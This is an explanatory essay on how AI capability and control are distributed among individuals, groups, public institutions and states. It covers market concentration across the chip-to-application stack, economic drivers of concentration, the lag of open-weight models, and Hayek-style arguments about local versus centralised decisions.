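# Distributing AI Among Individuals, Groups, Public Institutions and States: Pluralism and Concentration

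## What is distributed, and among whom

The distribution of artificial intelligence is a political and economic question about who holds advanced AI systems and the means of making them. A few companies or governments might hold nearly everything and set the terms on which everyone else uses it, or individuals, associations, public bodies and states might each hold systems of their own. Concentration means that a few holders have most of the capability or control in some part of the technology. Pluralism means that many independent holders have enough capability and control to pursue their own aims and resist one another. People who want AI spread widely worry about what a monopolist could do with it, while people who want it in fewer hands worry about misuse by unsupervised holders. The two camps can easily misunderstand each other, because "AI" and "holding" it can each mean several different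 things.

### The AI stack and the four levels

An AI service depends on a series of technical parts that engineers call the AI stack. Chips are specialised processors that do the arithmetic in training and running a model. Data centres house thousands of these chips and supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Data is the text, code, images and other records that a model learns from. A trained model is the set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that this learning produces. Applications are the products people use, such as a chatbot or a program for marking homework, and thousands can run on the same model.

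AI can be held at four levels: by individuals, groups, public institutions, and states or regions. A person who runs an image generator on a home computer holds AI as an individual. BigScience, a coalition of more than 1,000 volunteer developers, is a group that spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. A school with a tutoring model on its own server holds AI as a public institution. At the level of states and regions, the United States government uses export controls to limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can obtain. Real projects often involve more than one level. Hugging Face, a company, coordinated the BLOOM volunteers, and the French government funded the project, according to Seger, Ovadya and colleagues in *Democratising AI*.

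Companies are not one of these four levels, but they hold most of the stack today. The dispute is largely over how much of it individuals, groups, public institutions and states should hold themselves.

### Access and control

A holder may have any of five rights over a system: to use it, to inspect it, to alter it, to exclude others from it, and to switch it off. Someone who can only use a system, on terms that another party sets, has access but not control, which requires at least one of the other four rights. The table applies this list to three cases. The school in the table runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. The developer makes frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given time.

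| Right | Chatbot subscriber | School running an open-weight model | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes, on the provider's terms | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| Inspect | No | The weights, but seldom the training code | Yes |
| Alter | Settings and instructions only | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| Exclude others | No | From its own copy only | Yes |
| Switch off | Can only stop using it | Its own copy | The service, for everyone |

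The most common position is that of the subscriber. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model running on machines they do not control. Subscribers benefit from being able to switch to a competitor, but as Daly (2026) points out in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, a person may choose freely among the options and still have hardly any say in who sets them.

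The school, which holds the model's weights, has much more control. It can adapt the model to its curriculum, keep pupils' records on the premises, and go on using a version that the developer has abandoned. It gives up some capability in return. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. Developers also released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so even someone who holds the weights usually cannot check how they were produced.

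The right to exclude is easier to lose than the others. Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a language model, only to researchers and others whom it approved case by case. A week later, the weights had leaked to a public file-sharing network. In another case that Seger and colleagues describe, Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that clones a visual style, but an outsider reproduced it in 11 days and published the result. A developer that releases weights openly gives up this right permanently because nobody can recall the copies.

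Even the frontier developer's column needs a qualification, because all five rights apply to the model, which is only one part of the stack. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Their access to data centres therefore depends on contracts, much as a subscriber's access to a chatbot does.

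Because the rights are separable, a contract can transfer one without the others. Daly, who founded a project for decentralised digital infrastructure and so has a stake in the matter, proposes that before a school board or public agency signs a contract for an AI system, it publish what data the system requires, who may use the data, and who has the power to suspend the system when it fails. A board that negotiated the power to suspend the system would gain some control without owning any part of the model.

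### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies that promise to spread AI often say they are democratising it. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things the phrase can mean.

- Democratising use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use, for instance by cutting its price or simplifying its interface.
- Democratising development means helping more people take part in designing and building AI, as the BLOOM volunteers did.
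- Democratising profits means spreading the money. States can do this by taxation. Companies could also adopt a "Windfall Clause", which would bind them to donate a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded a substantial fraction, such as 1%, of the world's economic output.
- Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is used, built and shared.

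Siddarth, one of the co-authors, replaces "profits" with the broader "benefits" in a separate piece, *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*. These benefits include shared computing power and datasets as well as money. Siddarth also argues that work on use and development will make very little progress without matching investment in benefits and governance.

A policy can advance one of the four kinds of democratisation and set back another. For example, mainly pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from direct access to an AI tool for discovering drugs, and a malicious user could use the same tool to find toxins for chemical weapons. If a government asks a citizens' assembly whether to release the tool and the assembly votes to keep it restricted, honouring the vote advances the democratisation of governance but holds back that of use and development. If the developer publishes the weights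 anyway, it advances the democratisation of use and development but sets back that of governance. A tax on a monopolist's earnings spreads the profits but leaves the monopoly intact, and opening the monopolist's model to everyone may shrink the earnings available to tax.

Seger and colleagues resolve such conflicts in favour of governance. They argue that wide use, wide development and shared profits are valuable only insofar as they serve the interests and wishes of the people affected, and that democratic decisions are the way to find out what those are. This is persuasive for a single public with working institutions but harder to apply to a technology that crosses borders, as they acknowledge. Existing democratic bodies can decide only for democratic societies, and the volunteers who join open consultations may not represent anyone else. The most promising remedy they propose is deliberation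 by randomly selected panels, drawn from the whole world if necessary. Companies such as Meta have tried such deliberation on a large scale.

Democratic governance also differs from pluralism. A majority could vote to leave all the most capable models with one closely supervised company. That decision would be democratic, but no other holder would be strong enough to resist the company or the majority behind it.

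### Measuring pluralism and concentration

Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, tried to quantify pluralism with the AI Pluralism Index. The index defines AI as plural to the degree that the people it affects can shape its objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. This definition is closer to democratic governance than to a count of who holds AI. The index gives equal weight to four pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability.

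Coders score each producer from 0 to 1 on a list of indicators and give credit only for public, dated documents. Marketing pages receive no credit. A public consultation with published results can score 1 if the participants came from several regions of the world, and 0.5 if they came from one country. Each pillar's score is the average of its indicators, and the overall score is the average of the four pillar scores.

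In the pilot, with evidence up to September 2025, OpenAI scored 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20. Google DeepMind, Mistral AI and Stability AI scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta and Alibaba Cloud about 0.14. These scores exclude indicators for which the coders found no evidence, which were most of them. Coverage was about 40% for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. Mushkani's method also allows a lower bound, which counts each missing indicator as 0, and an upper bound, which counts it as 1. If the missing indicators are spread evenly across the pillars, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78, so the ranking is not very reliable.

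BigScience, with its thousand volunteers, also scored near 0.14, level with Meta. The index gives producers credit for documented procedures, and Mushkani acknowledges that it under-represents community projects, many of which are short-lived. It also gives some credit for commitments against concentrated power, such as guarantees that customers can export their data. But a sole supplier to the world could still score very well by consulting widely and publishing records of those consultations.

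To measure concentration itself, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If 100 homework applications have equal numbers of users, each has a share of 1%, and the index for applications is 100 × 1² = 100, which is very low. If all 100 run on the same model, one firm has 100% of the market for models, and the index for that market is 100² = 10,000, the highest possible. Pupils can choose among 100 applications, but a fault in the model or a price rise by its maker would affect all of them. If half the applications switched to a second firm's model, the index for models would fall to 5,000, while the index for applications would stay at 100. A claim that "the AI market" is or isn't competitive therefore means little unless it specifies which part of the stack was measured.

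### Where concentration lies in late 2026

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated stage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. A 90% share alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration above 8,000. Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, though an American expansion began operating in 2025. TSMC also depends on a small number of suppliers. Epoch AI identifies two chokepoints, the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch firm ASML and high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

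Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also the three largest companies renting out computing power through the cloud, and almost certainly the three largest for AI, according to Epoch AI's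 *AI Chip Owners*. These estimates draw on company disclosures and analysts' reports and omit chips smuggled into China, which could amount to a third of that country's total. By location, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The companies that use the chips are not always the ones that own them. Epoch AI's median estimates of use for December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together these come to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, though the error bars are wide. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI computing power probably goes elsewhere, and warns that the leading laboratories may take a much larger share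 within a few years. Some owners compete with the companies that rent from them. Google, for example, develops its own frontier models and rents computing power to Anthropic.

Data is the part of the AI stack whose distribution is hardest to determine, because several leading developers no longer disclose even the size of their training sets.

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, or 91.6%, and academia produced one on its own. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. By country, the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. Measuring concentration by number of releases makes the market look more competitive than it is, because the list is hand-picked and gives a model with a billion users the same weight as one with a few thousand. Treating each release as a unit of market share gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index across developers of only about 900,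 which looks like healthy competition.

In October 2026 Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a map of such alternatives for the Decentralization Research Center that draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They find that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else in the stack. They also find that these alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier, and that most fall outside a safety debate focused on a few frontier systems.

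The interviewees build or study such alternatives, so the map is good evidence that the systems exist but weaker evidence of how many people will choose them. Stanford HAI provides some independent support for the point about matching the frontier. It reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data.

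Vance-Law and Bligen's most general finding is that AI's development need not end in concentration. Thirty working systems cannot establish that on their own, because a cooperative or a city that trains its own model still has to run it on someone else's chips. Whether alternatives can spread from the upper parts of the stack to lower ones, such as chips, depends on why the lower ones became so concentrated.

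## Why AI capability gathers in few hands

The lower parts of the AI stack became concentrated mostly for ordinary economic reasons. Training a frontier model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so the developer with the most customers can charge each of them the least. Large developers also get more for their money, earn more to spend on the next model, and often have financial ties to their suppliers. Diffusion, the spread of techniques, models and skills from leaders to followers, erodes these advantages. How concentrated AI becomes depends largely on whether the advantages build up faster than diffusion erodes them.

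### The fixed cost of training

A fixed cost stays the same however many customers a company has. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, the model stays competitive for a year, and serving one subscriber for that year costs $50. A developer with 10 million subscribers must charge each of them $150 to break even, of which $100 pays for training. A developer with 500 million subscribers breaks even at $52. If the larger developer charges $100, it makes a large profit, while the smaller one would lose an average of $50 per subscriber by matching that price.

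Developers seldom publish the cost of a single training run, but their total spending on computing suggests what a newcomer would have to match. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover serving customers as well as training. Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling. At Anthropic's rate, a newcomer that raised enough money to match this year's budget would have a quarter of what it needed next year.

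The companies that build the data centres spend more still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion, for instance, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Much of the equipment wears out quickly, so companies have to keep spending to stay in the business. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years.

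### Returns to scale in computing and data

A company has increasing returns to scale if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. By one narrow measure, AI training has decreasing returns. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls by only about a tenth for each tenfold increase in computing power, so the leading company's extra spending reduces that error very little.

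Customers pay for finished work rather than low prediction error, but a small difference in error can determine whether a model completes a long task or fails halfway. If most customers choose whichever model is best, a developer with a slight lead can win a large share of the market.

Large developers can also buy computing power more cheaply. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributes mainly to computing power bought at short notice. Such power "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year deals, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A small developer may have to buy at short notice, because few suppliers would accept its promise to pay billions of dollars over several years.

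In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares today's AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Mainframes were large and expensive, and many people on the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. In the 1970s, Californian hobbyists set out to make computers small and cheap enough for individuals to own, and their movement produced the personal computer. Barak says AI is moving in the opposite direction. According to scaling laws, AI systems improve with more computing, data and power, so the systems and their data centres keep getting bigger. He worries that the few parties able to afford them will capture all the economic value, and that concentration of power could be the "default path". He doesn't think this is inevitable, because people, institutions and legislators can still choose how much efficiency to give up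 for individual autonomy.

Barak's comparison needs qualifying, because although the newest capabilities need ever larger data centres, any given capability soon becomes cheap. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. A school that wants help with marking can wait for the price to fall, but a hospital can't wait if it is defending its network against an attacker with a frontier model.

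The evidence for returns to scale in data is weaker. If its terms allow, a developer with many users can learn from their requests where its model fails. It can also afford to license more text and recordings than its rivals. But careful selection can partly make up for having less data, as the Allen Institute's small OLMo model showed.

### Revenue that pays for the next model

A good model brings in money, which buys computing power, which helps to train a better model. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and in the latest quarter its spending on computing and infrastructure equalled more than half its revenue. The company also hopes to use its models to speed up its own research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this as the core of the business plan in the company's filing for a public share sale, and writes that Anthropic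 expects to lose to its rivals if this effort fails. A developer that succeeded would gain an advantage that followers could not easily buy, especially if it kept its best models for internal use.

Revenue doesn't yet pay for all of this. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is around thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such commitments. Investors have supplied the difference so far. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

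Investors' expectations matter as well as sales, because a developer they expect to lead can raise the money to buy the computing power that keeps it in the lead. This process can also run in reverse. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

### Ownership across the stack

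Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains frontier models and sells applications built on them. It can profit from AI at any of these stages and cover losses at one with earnings from another. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win no matter which AI products succeed, because every developer needs more and more computing power. These companies can also afford to lose money for years while they find out what sells.

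Some suppliers have also invested in their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell computing power to Anthropic and have put money into it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, mostly held by "strategic business partners", that carries almost no voting rights. Partners with these shares still benefit if Anthropic grows, and a partner that also supplies its computing power has other ways to put pressure on it.

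Ownership of AI infrastructure can also affect competition among applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that either oligopolists or entrepreneurs will build the applications that reshape medicine and education, depending on who controls the infrastructure. For example, a company that sells both a model and an application can charge developers of competing applications more to use the model.

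So far, these forces have produced a small group of leaders and no single winner. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind. It is harder to tell whether such a group will stay the same size or shrink.

### Buterin's growth argument

In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a general reason to expect the number of leading actors to shrink. If returns to scale are increasing, an actor with twice the resources of another makes more than twice the progress. The next year it will have slightly more than twice the resources, and the gap will keep widening until one actor dominates.

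Buterin thinks two things have historically prevented this kind of concentration. One is diseconomies of scale, where large organisations waste effort on internal conflicts and communication. The other is diffusion, where knowledge spreads as employees change jobs, competitors take products apart, and poor countries learn from rich ones.

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how the argument works. A leader starts with resources of 2 and a follower with 1. Each grows every year at a rate of 0.3 × x^0.2, where x is its current size, so that

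next year's size = x × (1 + 0.3 × x^0.2)

In the first year, the leader, with twice the follower's resources, grows by 34%, a gain of 0.69. The follower grows by 30%, a gain of 0.30, so the leader makes 2.3 times as much progress. In a second version, the follower also gains 5% of the gap between them at the start of each year through diffusion.

| Year | Leader | Follower without diffusion | Ratio | Follower with diffusion | Ratio |
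|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.69 | 1.30 | 2.07 | 1.35 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 10.44 | 4.25 | 2.46 | 5.21 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 99.55 | 28.61 | 3.48 | 46.00 | 2.16 |

Without diffusion, the leader goes from twice the follower's size to about three and a half times. With diffusion, the ratio dips slightly and then starts to rise again, because the leader's growth advantage increases as both get larger while the follower still receives only 5% of the gap. By the tenth year, the follower would need to receive about 8.5% of the gap to stop the ratio from rising, so diffusion that is strong enough today may be too weak later.

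The result depends heavily on the exponent, 0.2, which represents the strength of returns to scale. If it were zero, both actors would grow by 30% a year and the ratio would stay at 2 even without diffusion. If diseconomies of scale made it negative, the follower would catch up. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI developers, but the near-tie among the three leading companies suggests it may not be very large for them.

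Buterin's more distinctive claim is that diffusion of control has weakened. Someone who bought a machine in the past could usually open it, learn how it worked and build another. Manufacturers can now sell software and hardware that customers can use but can't inspect or alter. Chatbots are an extreme case because millions of people have gained access to them while control has stayed with the providers. Buterin also expects automation to weaken diseconomies of scale, since a company that needs fewer employees has less trouble coordinating them.

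His remedy is mandatory diffusion, meaning rules that force knowledge and control to spread. He cites the European Union's standard for charging cables, China's requirements that foreign companies share technology, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on those whose makers share the technology. The proposal fits with d/acc, his programme of speeding up the development of defensive technology that is open to everyone.

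One objection to mandatory diffusion is that a developer forced to share its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. The illustration above favors Buterin's argument by assuming that diffusion doesn't slow the leader. A rule that did slow the leader would narrow the gap further, but it would leave everyone with less capability than they could have had. Some people would welcome that for frontier AI, but a case for mandatory diffusion still has to account for the lost capability.

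### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the clearest form of diffusion that also spreads control, and several analysts have measured how far they lag behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

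The lag of the best open model depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, has grown by a day each day since, and will drop abruptly when someone releases a better open model. At their launches, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and the earlier Kimi K3 was 95, so there is no obvious trend.

The lag also depends on what the analyst measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) shows that a single index can be misleading. In June, Dborin extended the trend on a popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3, the same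 day on which Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously. The average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

Even if a follower's lag stays the same, the leader's relative advantage can grow. In the illustration without diffusion, the follower stays about two and a half years behind the leader, yet the ratio between them rises from 2 to 3.5. The same can happen with real models. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and Mozilla's figures imply that it is 1.74 times the length open models can handle. If it doubled twice as fast and open models stayed 4.4 months behind, it would be three times the length open models can handle.

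The lag could well shrink. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents. In each, a frontier developer jumps ahead with an advance, and others then work out what it did. They can also train on the leader's outputs (distillation). By this account, open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era. But this trend is based on only two halvings, and it depends on which models and benchmarks are chosen to represent each era.

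However, leading developers' spending on computing is growing very fast, and most of the best open-weight models come from China, where developers have trouble obtaining advanced chips. Epoch AI finds China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain. Open developers could also withhold their best weights if releasing them stopped making commercial sense. Public comparisons probably already understate how far open models lag behind closed ones because, as Raschka notes, closed developers may reach a given score privately well before they release anything.

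### Four possible markets

How much this matters commercially depends on whether customers will pay extra for the best model. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Who gains, besides chip and computing suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
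| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Application developers and companies with good distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A great deal | The few producers that can afford the infrastructure, and some application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialised fields | Little | Companies with proprietary data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | A great deal | Frontier developers and the largest technology companies |

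In Generic AI, many companies can make models and none can charge much for them, as with medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, models are like oil, much the same whoever sells them but expensive to produce. In Specialized Frontiers, a company's own records give it a lasting advantage at one of many small frontiers, such as one for a branch of manufacturing. In Big AI, the trend that Barak describes continues, and application developers risk being squeezed by the companies whose models they use.

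Chip and computing suppliers gain in all four scenarios because models need their products to run, whoever makes the models. Cheap models reduce developers' profits but encourage people to use AI more, which requires more chips. Even in Generic AI, the scenario with the fewest barriers, Gahntz expects Europe to run its models on large cloud companies' infrastructure and on hardware from elsewhere. A government could therefore make the market for models competitive and still see most of the profit move to chip and computing suppliers. Gahntz, a Mozilla fellow who favours wider distribution, recommends measures that help in most of the scenarios, including interoperability rules and lower costs of switching between clouds.

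The market in late 2026 looks closest to Brent Crude AI. Three developers are nearly level, open-weight models are only months behind, prices are falling, and the capital required is enormous. Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume OpenAI sold through its API at the end of March. But customers don't yet treat models as fully interchangeable. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, even though Mozilla found in September that the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price.

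### If the investment boom ends

According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of the frontier developers. If investors came to expect one of the other three scenarios, they might stop paying for new data centres. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that a bust like those of the American railways could concentrate AI further by letting the dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first.

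History gives this some support. The United States had three booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896, and spending peaked in the early 1870s at nearly 5% of the country's output, according to Fortune (2026). The industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873. J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the mileage, as CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts.

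The largest technology companies have paid for much of the AI boom out of profits, whereas the railways depended on outside investors. This should leave the technology companies with more cash to survive a crash and buy up rivals. But Fitzgerald calculates that the four biggest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left after investment, over the past twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. Google alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases. A severe crash could hurt these companies too, and computing suppliers with empty data centres would be among the first to suffer, even if Gahntz is right that such suppliers gain once the market settles.

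Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the AI boom to the laying of optical fibre in the late 1990s and suggests that a crash could also let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. This seems more plausible for buildings and power connections, which last for decades, than for chips, which are obsolete within a few years. The dominant firms could still take over failed developers' staff, customers and models.

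Open-weight models might be the most widely useful thing left after an AI bust. CITP suggests they could support further innovation if regulation allows it. Schools, companies and governments would still have the copies they had already downloaded if a developer went bankrupt, but someone else would have to pay to train the next version.

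## Whether local knowledge still favours local decisions

Even if a few companies make the best AI models, many people could still decide how to use them. A café chain could rent a model and use it to run every branch from head office, or it could let each manager use it to run a branch independently. Economists have long had a strong argument for leaving such decisions to the manager, who knows things about the neighbourhood that head office cannot find out. Advanced AI may weaken that argument because it can collect and process far more local detail than head offices could before.

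### Dispersed knowledge and limited minds

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central board with enough information could direct a whole economy. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could ever have enough. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which steamer is about to sail half empty, or which warehouse has enough stock to cover a shortage.

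A central board would have trouble using local knowledge even if everyone wanted to help. To compile statistics, officials have to group together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also change daily, so a steamer may have sailed before the board issues its orders. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

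*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) presents Hayek's point as being about the nature of knowledge, not just the cost of sending it. Cheaper computing removes the obstacle if it was only cost. But if the knowledge changes too quickly for anyone to centralise, faster machines may only reduce the problem.

The man on the spot still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that he gets this information from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why. Hayek's case therefore depends both on local people having the knowledge and on prices coordinating their decisions without anyone in charge.

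Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and computing, developed the theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people have limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate, so they settle for an option that is good enough. In the Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) applied this limit to computers as well. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) added that a central planner could not do the calculations that markets avoid, even with the largest computers. Companies face the same limit. The top level of a large corporation typically allocates capital, chooses executives and makes long-range plans, and leaves most other decisions to the divisions.

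### Headquarters and local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, built a mathematical model to find when these arguments for local decisions would stop working. In the simplest version, a headquarters deals with two local managers who each run a café. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one.

Ownership affects how hard people work because contracts cannot cover everything. A café manager might spend months learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. When she and headquarters later divide the proceeds, each one's share depends partly on what it could earn without the other. If she owns the café, she could carry on alone, so learning local tastes strengthens her bargaining position. If headquarters owns it, she could not, so she has less reason to make the effort. Headquarters,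 however, has more reason to invest in the network when it owns the cafés.

The trade-off has two parameters. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which directing the cafés jointly multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. If λ is 1.5, the effort is worth 50% more. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction (from 0 to 1) of the effort's value before any coordination gain that the manager could obtain without headquarters.

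Central ownership produces the greater surplus, meaning total value minus the cost of effort, if

λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the Shapley value, the rule for dividing the proceeds. It gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. In a manager's incentives, working with only headquarters has a weight of 1/6 and working alone a weight of 1/2. Central ownership contributes λ/6 and local ownership contributes 1/6 + α/2, so central ownership contributes more when λ exceeds 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

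The result reverses if local knowledge cannot be transferred. Suppose a café is useless without its own manager's knowledge. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café doesn't help it, because it can't run that café without the other manager's knowledge. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the cafés, but the managers have stronger incentives if they own them. Local ownership is therefore better, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of effort.

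Simon's limit enters when there are N managers and headquarters can process only K of their cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership wins when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, the thresholds are as follows.

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Coordination gain above which central ownership wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

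At K = 25, coordination would have to make effort almost five times as valuable, which few businesses could expect. At K = 100, it would only have to make effort just over 20% more valuable.

Both inequalities are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can be better even below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own investment matters much more than the managers'. So a coordination gain of 3 with K at 25 doesn't show that the managers should own the cafés.

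The third result also compares only two extremes, in which headquarters owns all the cafés or none. A headquarters that can process 25 cafés might own those and leave the other 75 to their managers. In slides for a September 2025 workshop on *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) describe a gradual shift of this kind, in which more local knowledge moves to the centre as K rises.

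### How AI could move decisions to the centre

AI can make local knowledge transferable. Software can turn paper records into searchable data, and a model can learn an experienced worker's habits from call transcripts. Models also find patterns that nobody working locally knew about, such as signs of fraud across millions of payments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Walmart's analysts can now learn from sales records how loyal a customer is to peppermint ice cream, which only a shopkeeper may once have known.

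AI also raises K. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. By 2025, models could take in hundreds of pages at once, and some a couple of thousand. They could also retrieve relevant facts from much larger stores and produce answers faster and more cheaply than before.

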